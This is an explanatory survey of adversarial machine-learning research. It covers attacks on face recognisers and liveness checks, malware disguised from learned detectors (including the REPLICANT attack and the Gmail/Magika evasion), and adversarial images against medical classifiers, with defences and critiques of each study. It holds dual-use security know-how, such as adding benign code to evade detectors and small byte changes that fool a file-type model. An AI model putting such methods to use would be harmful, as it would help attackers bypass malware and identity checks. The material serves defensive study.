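The model with by far the most training data did worst, probably in part because its designers had not trained it specifically to tell faces apart. GhostFaceNet and buffalo_l were trained on the same collection but behaved differently. Fitzsimmons and Czajka point out that GhostFaceNet is much smaller, with 0.82 million parameters compared with 25 million for buffalo_l.

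These results deserve some caution because the test was easier than real verification. The researchers compared frames within the same short clip, not a disturbed frame with a clean enrolled photograph. They conclude that the best defence is to choose a model trained with ArcFace's method, which pushes different people's embeddings apart by a fixed angle. But GhostFaceNet used that method and still got slightly worse, and ArcFace itself had the most false acceptances of third persons in their Ghost Attack, so a training method that helps against one disturbance may not help against another.

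### Training the recogniser to resist

Adversarial training addresses perturbations and computed patterns, whether added digitally or worn. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that a recogniser trained against one attack often remains vulnerable to others. They also describe filters that try to detect altered pictures or clean them before they reach the recogniser. Some systems clean only the pictures that a detector has flagged, because cleaning every picture would alter genuine faces and cause more of them to be wrongly rejected.

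The infrared experiment by Xie and colleagues contains a useful comparison, although they did not design it to test defences. One of their four recognisers, LightCNN-Rob, is a version of LightCNN trained with adversarial patches, a published defence against physical attacks. The table gives the share of video frames on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack in front of the camera | LightCNN | LightCNN-Rob |
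|---|---|---|
| Computed marks | 83.49% | 70.82% |
| Printed glasses | 55.44% | 78.74% |
| Marks in random places | 28.86% | 50.28% |

In physical tests, the defended version did better against the computed marks but worse against the other two attacks, including marks that nobody had optimised. The defence looked more convincing in digital tests. When the attacker designed glasses with full knowledge of the model, dodging succeeded in about 99% of cases against LightCNN and 61–81% against the defended version, across three face collections. Because the number of volunteers is unknown, the physical results can't establish that the defence does harm, but they suggest that a gain on digital pictures may not hold in front of a camera.

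Even a perfectly robust recogniser would accept a printed photo of Anna, because it would correctly identify the face as hers. The system needs another component to check whether Anna is physically present.

### Telling a live face from an artefact

That component is presentation-attack detection. It judges whether the sensor is looking at a live person, using clues such as the texture of paper, the pattern of a screen, blinking, or the way skin reflects infrared light. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard that deals with testing, keeps three error rates apart:

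- **APCER**, the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine
- **BPCER**, the share of genuine people that the detector classifies as attacks
- **IAPAR**, the share of impersonation attacks that the system accepts as the victim

A tester has to report the first two together, since a detector that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER. Many papers give the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the setting where they are equal. If a detector runs at an equal error rate of 12.5% and the recogniser accepts 99% of the artefacts, an attacker succeeds in about 12.4% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about a third, though repeated attempts with the same artefact are unlikely to be independent. The detector would also reject one in eight attempts by genuine users.

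The 12.5% figure is the best result Ibsen and colleagues obtained on T-shirts in 2022, by combining depth measurements with a program that had learned only what genuine faces look like. They note that detectors typically perform about this well on a kind of artefact missing from their training data. In earlier research on unfamiliar attacks, the average equal error rate was 12% for one method and 6.72% for a newer one. Errors can be even higher when the dataset changes. A detector trained on one collection of attacks had an average error of 29.1% on a higher-quality collection made by related methods, where guessing would give 50%.

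In face recognition, scarce labels matter most for new kinds of attack. A developer can collect millions of faces and thousands of printed photographs, but has no examples of an artefact that nobody has used yet. For the T-shirt database, researchers first had to make the shirts.

One way around the shortage is a rule that needs no examples. In 2026 Ibsen and colleagues used software to locate the faces and the whole person in the picture. If the lowest face is too far below the top of the person, the system reports an attack. This check separated the T-shirt attacks from the genuine recordings without error.

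That perfect score comes from a single database, recorded in one bright room against a white wall, with genuine recordings of 19 people. The researchers also chose the threshold that worked best on the same recordings. The rule assumes that only one person is in view, so it suits a border gate that admits travellers one by one much better than a busy street. The researchers point out that it gives no protection against a photograph held in front of the face, so it can only supplement a general detector.

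Detectors also fail on familiar attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that three of them classified 80–96% of strongly attacked frames in the Ghost Attack as live. But the same detectors also classified 90–95% of the pictures without the illusion as live, when they should have rejected them all as photographs of a laptop screen. For two of the three, adding the illusion lowered the share that passed. The experiment shows that these detectors were poor at spotting screens, but it can't show that the illusion defeats a detector that works.

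### What depth and infrared add

Depth sensing protects against flat artefacts. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to measure its shape, so it can tell a face from a flat sheet of paper. This is probably why the phones with depth sensors did so well in the Which? tests. Recent Pixels reach Android's highest security class for biometrics with an ordinary camera and machine learning, so depth sensing is not strictly necessary.

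Measuring depth may not expose a mask or a shirt worn by a person, since both have depth. The Ghost Attack experiments did not include a sensor that projects a pattern to measure depth. Depth measurements also do little against dodging, because a real person with a patch on her face still has a normally shaped head.

Near-infrared cameras can help expose prints, screens, make-up and masks, which reflect that light differently from skin. The marks that Xie and colleagues used show the limit of this protection, because the face behind them was live and the attack fooled the recogniser rather than any check for a real person. A system that switches to infrared to detect photographs still needs a recogniser that can handle altered infrared images.

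### Video that never passed through the lens

Injected video bypasses any defence that depends on the scene in front of the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks presented to that sensor, so a good result under the standard does not show that a system can resist a false feed introduced behind the sensor. The standard also omits electronic interference with the camera, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka propose adding to future versions. VeriLook follows the standard's recommendations on detecting presentation attacks, but interference still made it fail to match 22% of the people in their test.

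Checks on the feed are meant to confirm that the picture came from a particular camera at a particular moment. A camera can sign each frame with a secret key, and the recogniser can reject frames without a valid signature. Signing is easiest where one company controls both the camera and the software, as on a phone, and much harder for a bank that verifies customers through whatever webcam they own. An app can also check for a response to an unpredictable prompt, such as an instruction to turn the head or a flash of coloured light from the screen. This defeats a prerecorded video but not necessarily one that software generates on the spot. The tests of patches, prints, shirts and illusions described here do not evaluate checks on the feed, because all those artefacts are placed in front of a working camera, which would sign a picture of a printed photograph just as it would sign a picture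 of its owner.

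## How is malware disguised from learned detectors, and what has made that harder?

Malware authors can disguise a program from a learned detector by adding harmless material until the detector's score drops, without changing the harmful code. In one very large test, an attacker who saw only the detectors' verdicts hid 78.8% of malicious Android apps this way. Training detectors on disguised programs makes this much harder, as does ignoring the features that are easiest to change. Both defences work mainly against changes the developer anticipated, and they usually lead to more missed malware or false alarms.

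### What a detector reads

The oldest detectors search files for signatures, which are patterns copied from known malware. They are fast, but they miss malware that nobody has catalogued yet. Learned detectors are meant to catch this too. Some read a program's raw bytes, while others read a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. For Android apps, the list usually has hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no entries.

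A detector can also run the program in a sealed environment and record its behaviour. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, explain that active malware can't easily hide its purpose, but that some malware detects the test environment and stays inactive there. Running every file also takes more time and equipment than static detection, which never runs the program. Static detection is more common, and the experiments described here all concern static detectors.

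### A changed program must still run

Suppose a detector has learned that malicious apps often ask for permission to send text messages. A feature-space attack changes that entry from yes to no in the app's list of features, and the detector's score drops. To use this attack in practice, the attacker must change the app itself, but removing the permission stops the app from sending the expensive messages it was written to send.

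A problem-space attack changes the program itself. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) give four conditions for such an attack. The change must be possible in practice, preserve the program's malicious behaviour, leave the program looking plausible to someone who inspects it, and survive any clean-up before the detector reads the file. These conditions favour adding over removing, because an attacker can usually add ordinary code without breaking anything, whereas removing a feature may disable the program.

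Gimenez and colleagues point out that a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the input, means little for malware because the victim never looks at a program's bytes. Unlike an image, which can be altered in many ways but only slightly, a program can be altered in only a few ways but to an almost unlimited extent.

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) used the same methods to alter harmless programs so that detectors flagged them. This worked about as often as hiding malware did. An attacker could use it to get a company's legitimate software blocked.

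### Few samples and ageing labels

A malware family is a group of programs with the same purpose but different code. Malware is plentiful overall, but most families have few samples. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) used a collection of 57,293 malicious Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, divided into 582 families. Only 57 families had at least 100 samples. The other 525 averaged about ten each, for a total of 5,319.

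To imitate the start of a new campaign, Rullo trained MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on five samples of one family and about 44,500 samples of other malware. Rullo then tested it on the family's ten newest samples, and repeated this for all 57 larger families. MalConv caught all ten samples in 34 families, but it missed 10.5% of samples overall and caught only one of the ten in the worst family. Five examples are therefore often enough if the detector was also trained on plenty of other malware, much as few-shot learning relies on auxiliary classes. The miss rate in a real campaign is probably higher, because MalConv's training set could include malware from other families that appeared after the test samples.

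Because antivirus products disagree, researchers often label Android apps by counting how many products flag them. McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and labelled an app malicious if at least two products flagged it. Raising the threshold to four cut the share of 2022 malware that the detectors misclassified from 63.8% to 46.9%. The stricter rule removes doubtful cases, so the choice of rule alone can make a detector look much better.

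McFadden and colleagues also measured how quickly labels become less useful as they age. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 score of 80%. Their seven detectors, which ranged from simple linear models to neural networks, averaged 80.4% in the first month after the training period and 26.7% over three years.

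Adding 400 newly labelled apps each month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them, raised the three-year average substantially, to 49.8%. A company would probably gain less, since the experiment assumes that correct labels are available every month.

### Inventing samples of a new family

Data augmentation makes up for missing samples with artificial ones. Producing working variants of malware is slow, because someone has to check that each one still runs and still does harm. Rullo's method, Phantomware, avoids this by producing only embeddings. It starts from the embedding *g* of a harmless program that lies close to the new family or at the edge of the harmless programs, and shifts it:

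$$\tilde m = g + \alpha\,\Delta$$

Here Δ points from the harmless programs towards the family's known samples, with most weight on the entries that best separate the two groups. The number α is chosen at random between 0.1 and 1. Rullo labelled 50 of these artificial embeddings as malware and retrained only the detector's last layer.

In the 23 families where MalConv had missed samples, the number caught rose from 170 to 218 out of 230. Using 500 artificial embeddings instead of 50 did not help further. However, false alarms rose from under 1% of harmless programs to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

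Lowering the original detector's threshold would also catch more malware and cause more false alarms. The detection rates alone don't show how much better Phantomware is than this adjustment. Rullo picked the 23 families because MalConv had failed on their test samples, but a defender couldn't know about those failures at the start of a campaign.

The alternative is to retrain the detector on disguised versions of the real samples. Rullo did this with 11 published attacks, and the result was about as good as Phantomware in 18 of the 23 families. But generating the disguised versions took about 655 minutes per family, against six for Phantomware, and false alarms exceeded 10% for three families. The number of disguised versions also varied unpredictably, from 2 to 155 per family.

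### An attacker who sees only the verdict

REPLICANT is a program that learns by trial and error how to disguise malicious apps. At each step it either adds a piece of code from an ordinary app or submits the malicious app to a detector. It first trains on a surrogate model, receiving a reward for each app that gets past the detector and a small penalty for every change and every failed submission. Then it attacks the real target, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless", and it can submit each app at most 20 times.

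McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors with three feature lists and two training years, trying all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. They always trained the surrogate and target on different apps.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Malware hidden | Average submissions per app |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| List of features | 78.8% | 7.6 |
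| Type, features and training year | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All pairings | 78.8% | 7.4 |

When the researchers disguised apps to evade the surrogate and reused them unchanged on the target, only 43.3% evaded detection. REPLICANT does better because it keeps adapting to the target's classifications. Transferability tests that only reuse existing examples can therefore greatly underestimate the success of an attacker who can make a few submissions to the target.

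The attack's high success rate came mostly from having a large supply of harmless code to add. A version that chose its changes and submissions at random still hid 59.4% of the malware, and learning raised that by about 19 percentage points. The best earlier attack hid 65.2%.

REPLICANT also succeeded more often as the target aged. It hid 70.0% of malware from the year in which the target's training data ended, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years after and 95.4% from three years after. This supports the idea that ageing labels make a detector easier to fool, although the experiment did not vary the number of labels.

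The 78.8% figure covers only malware that all the detectors had caught before the attack. It rises to 94.1% under the stricter labelling rule, partly because better labels also give the attacker a better surrogate. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code would change the features, and ran the evaluation on those features. The result therefore assumes that the pieces still work when an attacker combines many of them in a real app.

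### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Few experiments have tested a finished product. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail first runs a quick search for signatures in attachments. A neural network called Magika then helps to identify the type of file, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Google had reported that Magika let it send 11% more files to specialised scanners. But an attacker who can make a PDF look like another type of file does not have to fool the PDF scanner.

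Gmail ran Magika with the parameters Google had published, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever the file's length. When the researchers ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, changing only bytes that don't affect what the file does. Changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on how many they could change.

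The 90% figure applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. To test Gmail itself, the researchers emailed one malicious PDF that popular antivirus products already missed. They also had to get it past Gmail's simpler file-type checks and send it without its usual extension, so some recipients' computers might not have opened it. Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled. This one test shows that the weakness was real, but not how often the attack would have worked. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using such methods.

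A shortage of data can't explain why Magika failed. The paper that introduced it, *Magika* (2024), describes a dataset of 26 million files for training and testing, spread evenly over 113 types. Each type had about 230,000 files, 46 times as many as CIFAR-10 has training images per class. Labels were also easy to get, because a file's extension usually reveals its type and the developers only had to check for mistakes. Magika was about 99% accurate on ordinary files but still very easy to fool, like the undefended image network that Carmon and colleagues trained on 550,000 pictures.

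This counts against the claim that a model is easy to fool because it was trained on few labels. It doesn't show that labels are irrelevant, because Magika recognises file types rather than malware, and its training data are balanced, so common types can't be compared with rare ones. More obvious reasons for the weakness are that Magika's parameters are published and that it reads only a small number of bytes.

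Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported support for more than 200 file types, and Google says the current model's dataset contains about 100 million files. Even so, Google had trouble finding enough examples of new, specialised and outdated formats.

### What Gmail changed

The simplest defence was to keep the published model but use a privately retrained copy in Gmail. With one surrogate model, a 10-byte attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% against the published model. But the attacker could regain most of the lost success rate by training more surrogates. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files from public sources to train theirs, so keeping Google's training data private offered little protection.

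Changing which bytes the network reads also made attacks harder to transfer at first, but an attacker with thousands of surrogates could again succeed in over 90% of cases.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. When the researchers trained the network to withstand changes to 10 bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and at 15 bytes it fell below 90%. If the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, almost every attack succeeded. Google had plenty of labelled files, so abundant data doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will keep accuracy acceptable.

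The defence Google put into production scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many. Accuracy falls sharply as rounds are added, because they hide the file's structure from the network as well as from the attacker. With one round, Nasr and colleagues report little loss of accuracy and a delay of less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded in only 20% of cases.

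The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes overstates the benefit of scrambling, because the first attacker knew the network's parameters and the second did not. The privately retrained copy shows that secrecy alone makes a large difference at first. Scrambling also adds resistance to an attacker who trains hundreds of surrogates.

Attackers can also change 50 bytes without much difficulty, since most file formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that changing many bytes at random could still fool the defended network. Their main test covered only attacks prepared on surrogates. Someone who obtained the key, or who could submit a very large number of files and watch the results, might still get through. The advantage of a secret key over a secret design is that Google could replace the key after a leak,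 although it would have to retrain the network.

### Training on disguised apps

Adversarial training did better on Android, at least against attackers who used the same kinds of change as in training. McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds in which they attacked a detector, added the successful disguises to its training data and retrained it. They did this once with a version of REPLICANT that had access to the detector's scores, and once with an older attack that always makes the change that lowers the score most. The table shows averages over the seven detectors, all under white-box attack.

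| Attack used in training | Malware hidden by REPLICANT | Malware hidden by the older attack | F1 score without an attack, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not listed | Not listed | 80.4% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |

Training the detectors against REPLICANT protected them better than training against the older attack did, even when they faced the older attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to REPLICANT trying many different combinations as it learns, while the older attack keeps finding similar disguises.

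Individual models varied widely around these averages. After training against REPLICANT, one neural network, HCC, still let through 51.2% of malware under the older attack. The loss in ordinary performance ranged from almost nothing to 18 points for SecSVM, a linear model whose F1 score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%. An F1 score doesn't separate missed malware from false alarms, a distinction that matters to a company that has to deal with the complaints.

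The protection also depends heavily on knowing what the attacker can do. In another experiment, the defender had only half of the available pieces of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half hid 8.7% of the malware, while an attacker who could use all of them hid 91.3%. The Gmail experiment had a similar result when the attacker exceeded the number of bytes used in training. Malware authors can always look for new harmless code to add, so doing adversarial training once isn't enough.

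McFadden and colleagues therefore combined it with the monthly relabelling. The table gives averages over three years.

| How the developer maintains the detector | F1 score without an attack | Malware hidden, white-box attack | Malware hidden, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| 400 new labels each month | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
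| Adversarial training once, then 400 new labels each month | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| New labels and adversarial training each month | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Fresh labels restored much of the detectors' ordinary performance but barely reduced the success of attacks. Updating an adversarially trained detector with them removed some of its protection, unless the developer also trained it on adversarially altered versions of the new malware. Label scarcity and vulnerability to attack are largely separate problems for these detectors.

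The very low success rates in the last row make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attackers in this experiment learned their strategy before the defence was in place and never updated it. Against a detector that had undergone adversarial training once, this kind of attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time, while one that learned afresh succeeded 9.9% of the time in the earlier test. An attacker that adapted would probably do better against the monthly method too.

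### Scores that can only rise

Attackers usually disguise malware by adding ordinary, harmless features, and Gimenez and colleagues tried to make this method useless. Suppose a simple detector gives an app 3 points for sending text messages and 2 points for starting by itself, subtracts half a point for every ordinary feature, and raises an alarm at 3 points or more. A malicious app with both suspicious features and two ordinary ones scores 4. If its author adds four more ordinary features, the score falls to 2 and the detector misses the app. A detector that never subtracts points would give the app 5, however many ordinary features its author added.

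This is a monotonic detector, meaning that its score never falls when a feature increases. To guarantee robustness, the attacker must also be unable to lower any feature. In symbols, if φ(*P*) is the list of features for program *P*, *P′* is any disguised version that the attacker can make, and *f* is the detector's score, then

$$\phi(P) \le \phi(P') \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')).$$

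If the detector flags a program before the attack, it will still flag the program afterwards. The proof holds for changes of any size, but only for the kinds the developer has considered.

The monotonic detector ignores signs that a program is harmless, which are what an attacker can most easily fake, but those signs also help distinguish legitimate programs from malware. A legitimate messaging app might have the same two suspicious features and twenty ordinary ones. The first detector would give it −5 points and let it through, while the monotonic detector would give it 5 points and raise a false alarm.

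Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features by hand that they expected an attacker couldn't easily lower. They assumed that the attacker has no access to the malware's source code, which is plausible for criminals who rent malware but not for the person who wrote it. They also built ERDALT, a neural network that learns suitable combinations of features from examples of attacks. For example, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer, *L*, learns sums of this kind, and the layers after it are monotonic.

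Each known type of change alters the features by a fixed amount δ, and training pushes *L*(δ) to be zero or more in every entry. Because *L* is linear, a series of changes then has the effect

$$L\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i L(\delta_i) \ge 0,$$

so no combination of them can lower the score. This is a proof only if the developer knows every possible change and its effect is the same for every program. With a limited set of examples, ERDALT's robustness is something to measure rather than a guarantee.

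The researchers trained detectors on 120 families of Windows malware and tested them on 550 others, which is a useful check of how well they recognise new families. They then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, and counted a program as resistant only if every attack failed.

| Detector and defence | AUC without an attack | Programs that resisted every attack |
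|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no defence | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | 0.976 | About 95% |
| Random forest, easily lowered features removed | 0.952 | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Neural network, no defence | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |
| Monotonic trees, 40 hand-picked features | 0.762 | 100% |

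A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, beat ERDALT on both measures when the researchers removed the features that the example attacks could lower. ERDALT did outperform an ordinary neural network, but these results give a developer little reason to choose it over the simpler method. The detector with the guarantee had by far the lowest AUC in the table.

A detector that resists all attacks on 200 programs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Each attack had only 60 seconds per program, and all came from one published collection, so an attacker with more time and different methods might do better. AUC is also a poor guide to daily use because it averages over all thresholds. A company would want to know how much malware a detector catches when it flags, say, one harmless file in 10,000.

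Certified smoothing offers another kind of proof. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change below a certain size can reverse the result. Gimenez and colleagues report that smoothing greatly reduced accuracy in earlier work on Windows malware. The guarantee also covers only small changes, so it is of little use against malware authors.

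### Defences that failed a second test

Some of the strongest claims for malware defences depended on testing with weak attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) re-tested eight Android detectors, most of them with published defences. The best, PAD-SMA, had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes. A new attack defeated it in 36.34% of cases when changing fewer than ten features, in 89.79% with up to 50 changes and in 94.56% with no limit.

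The defences' earlier success was partly due to a mismatch between the attacks and the data. Many attacks come from image research and calculate fractional changes, but an Android feature is either present or absent. Suppose an attack raises three absent features from 0 to 0.4. Rounding at 0.5 returns all three to 0, which undoes the attack, even though adding one of the features might have worked. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi kept one such attack and improved only the rounding. Its success rate rose from 8.25% to 36.82% against PAD-SMA, and from 49.45% to 100% against an undefended network.

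The four defences that rely on a second model meant to recognise altered apps did worst, failing in over 90% of cases with fewer than ten changes and in every case with 20. Two adversarially trained detectors failed less often against small changes, but they failed in 99.45% and 96.62% of cases when the attacker had no limit. PAD-SMA was slightly more robust than either under large changes, but it needed much more computing power and was less accurate on harmless apps.

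Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave their attacker full knowledge of each detector and changed lists of features rather than real apps. An attacker who had to keep an app working would probably succeed less often. But McFadden and colleagues found a 91.3% success rate when the attacker had unfamiliar code to add, so similar failures can occur even when every change corresponds to real code.

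## Can attacks change what a medical imaging model reports, and would a doctor notice?

Attacks can reverse almost every answer a medical imaging model gives, at least when the attacker knows the model's parameters. Whether a doctor would notice depends on what the attacker changed. A radiologist may well look at the scan, and faint noise leaves the disease visible. If the attacker alters the disease itself, the radiologist has much less evidence to work from. Five breast radiologists who were looking for forged mammograms caught between 29% and 71% of them.

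### Three classifiers that gave the opposite answer

Much later work builds on experiments that Finlayson and colleagues published in 2019. They used three ResNet-50 models for yes-or-no classification. One detected diabetic eye disease that needed a referral in photographs of the retina, one detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one detected malignant skin lesions. They attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is 1% or 2% of the brightness range, depending on how they scaled the pixels. For the black-box version, they prepared the attack on a separately trained network of the same design.

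They also tried a visible patch that covers part of the image. They computed one patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that it would work on any scan. As a control, they pasted in a piece of a real image that the model had classified very confidently. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Images shown to the model | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
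| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 0% means that the attack made every answer wrong, whereas random guessing would get about 50% right. The models' average confidence under white-box PGD was 100%, higher than on unaltered images, so a doctor who double-checked only uncertain results would have checked none of these.

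In the black-box tests, the attacker had a strong advantage because the surrogate model had the same design as the target, started from the same public model and was trained on the same images. Even so, the skin model classified more than a third of the attacked images correctly.

With the control patch, the model was still 92.1% accurate on chest X-rays, but its AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. This can happen if most of the X-rays are of healthy patients, because a model that nearly always answers "healthy" is then usually right. The computed patches were far more damaging, with AUCs of 0.004 or less.

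A pattern worn on the face has to work in changing light and at changing angles. Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical scans are easier to attack because hospitals take them in standard positions with standard exposure. However, they added their patches digitally and did not test one in front of a real camera.

### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. They tested ResNet-50 models on images of eyes, chests and skin, and found that white-box attacks nearly always succeeded even when each pixel could change by less than 1/255, or one brightness level. At 1/255, the PGD attack cut accuracy to 0% on eye and chest images and 0.43% on skin images. They report that attacks on everyday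 photographs often need more than 8/255.

That comparison is not a fair one. The figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, while Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. With two classes this makes no difference, because there is only one wrong answer. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, forcing one particular mistake is much harder than forcing any mistake. The fine-tuning experiments by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues offer a closer comparison. There, PGD at 1/255 cut accuracy on 256 classes of everyday objects to about 10%, so models for ordinary photographs can also be very fragile at this budget. (Their network was a vision transformer, so even this comparison is rough.)

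The chest model is also a weak example because it was poor at telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones even without an attack. It classified 93.99% of clean X-rays correctly, but its AUC was only 0.61.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they found. The first is that scans are full of biological texture, which draws the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. They regard this as a partial answer, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too. Their main explanation is that ResNet-50 is far too large for such simple tasks. To examine this, they shifted images in two directions, one that raises the network's own error and one computed from surrogate models, and plotted the error at each step. The error rose very steeply around the scans and stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

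Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested the effect of network size more directly by training five networks on the same scans. Besides chest X-rays and skin images, they used OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. All five networks classified between 95% and 97.5% of the clean images correctly. The table gives the networks' accuracy under PGD.

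| Network | Chest X-ray | Skin | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT, a small network with five layers | 88.37% | 92.63% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.07% | 53.30% | 55.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.10% | 38.17% | 35.23% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.43% | 41.83% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83% | 43.63% | 36.13% |

On the same X-rays, one network kept 88% of its answers right and another kept less than 1%, so the choice of network matters a great deal.

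The table doesn't establish a general rule about network size, however. The budgets differ between columns because Rodriguez and colleagues report each dataset at the budget where the gap between networks was widest. On skin and OCT images, making the network larger than ResNet-20 made little difference. The most robust network isn't a ResNet, so something about its design other than its size may have helped. On X-rays, PGD was also hardly more effective against it than a one-step attack (88.37% against 88.83%). The network may really be that smooth, or PGD may have missed its weak points. An attack that uses no gradients would help to tell which.

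Attackers who don't know a model's parameters find it harder to change its output without visibly altering the image. In the black-box experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, perturbations above 1% of the brightness range began to be visible in at least one kind of image, and even at 1% the effect on some chest and lymph-node models was modest.

A large network fine-tuned on a simple medical task can fail under white-box attacks whose changes to the image are far too small to see. Ma and colleagues claim more than the evidence supports, because it remains unproven that scans are easier to attack than photographs when the network, the number of classes and the attacker's goal are the same.

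### Newer attacks on skin, eyes and blood

Standard attacks scatter noise over the whole image, including areas no doctor would use for a diagnosis. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) confined the noise to the lesion in *LatAtk*. One network outlines the lesion, and another generates noise inside the outline. The second network learns to raise the surrogate model's error, shift the surrogate's attention away from the features it relied on, and preserve the image's fine texture. The researchers expected the attack to transfer well because different classifiers tend to rely on similar features of a lesion.

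On retinal photographs graded into five stages of diabetic eye disease, the attack succeeded in 90.30% of cases on average. When the eye and skin images were each regrouped into two classes, the average was 89.00% for eyes but only 37.44% for skin. In these two-class tests, the attack beat the best older one by only 2.05 percentage points for eyes and 1.45 for skin.

These success rates probably overstate how well the attack works. The paper's formula counts an attack as successful if the surrogate was right about the original image and the target is wrong about the altered one, but the target might have been wrong about the original too. The paper also gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and at 0.1 the noise could be plainly visible. Li and colleagues used an image similarity formula to measure how well the noise was hidden, and did not show the images to doctors.

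In malaria screening, there may be no doctor to check the images. A model on a phone attached to a microscope is appealing because it can work where trained microscopists are scarce. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested models of this kind on 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected. They shrank their main model, a vision transformer called Swin-Tiny, from 110 to 28 megabytes by rounding its parameters to 8-bit integers, and it still classified about 98% of cells correctly.

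Rounding helped against a one-step attack but not against a stronger one. Under the one-step attack, the rounded model kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 (about eight brightness levels), all three models in the comparison, including the rounded one, fell to 0% accuracy, classifying every infected cell as healthy and every healthy cell as infected.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the misleading first result to gradient masking, in which rounding leaves an attacker without a usable gradient. That explanation doesn't fit their published procedure, which computes the gradients on the unrounded original model. More likely, the one-step attack transferred poorly from the original to the rounded copy, while PGD transferred well. If so, the practical lesson is that anyone who has the original model can break the rounded copy.

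An attack prepared on a different kind of network did much worse. With MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, as the surrogate, the rounded Swin-Tiny classified 81% of cells correctly even at ε = 0.1. This was a single pairing, and an attacker who guessed the right type of network might do better. The researchers simulated the small device on an ordinary processor and did not test physical tampering with the blood smear.

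### When the doctor can still see the disease

The faint noise added in these attacks does not visibly change a tumour, a collapsed lung or a damaged retina, so Ma and colleagues expect the attacks to have very limited impact on a diagnosis when medical experts are involved. A radiologist who sees an obvious tumour when the software reports "no cancer" has good reason to distrust the software, even if she has never heard of adversarial examples.

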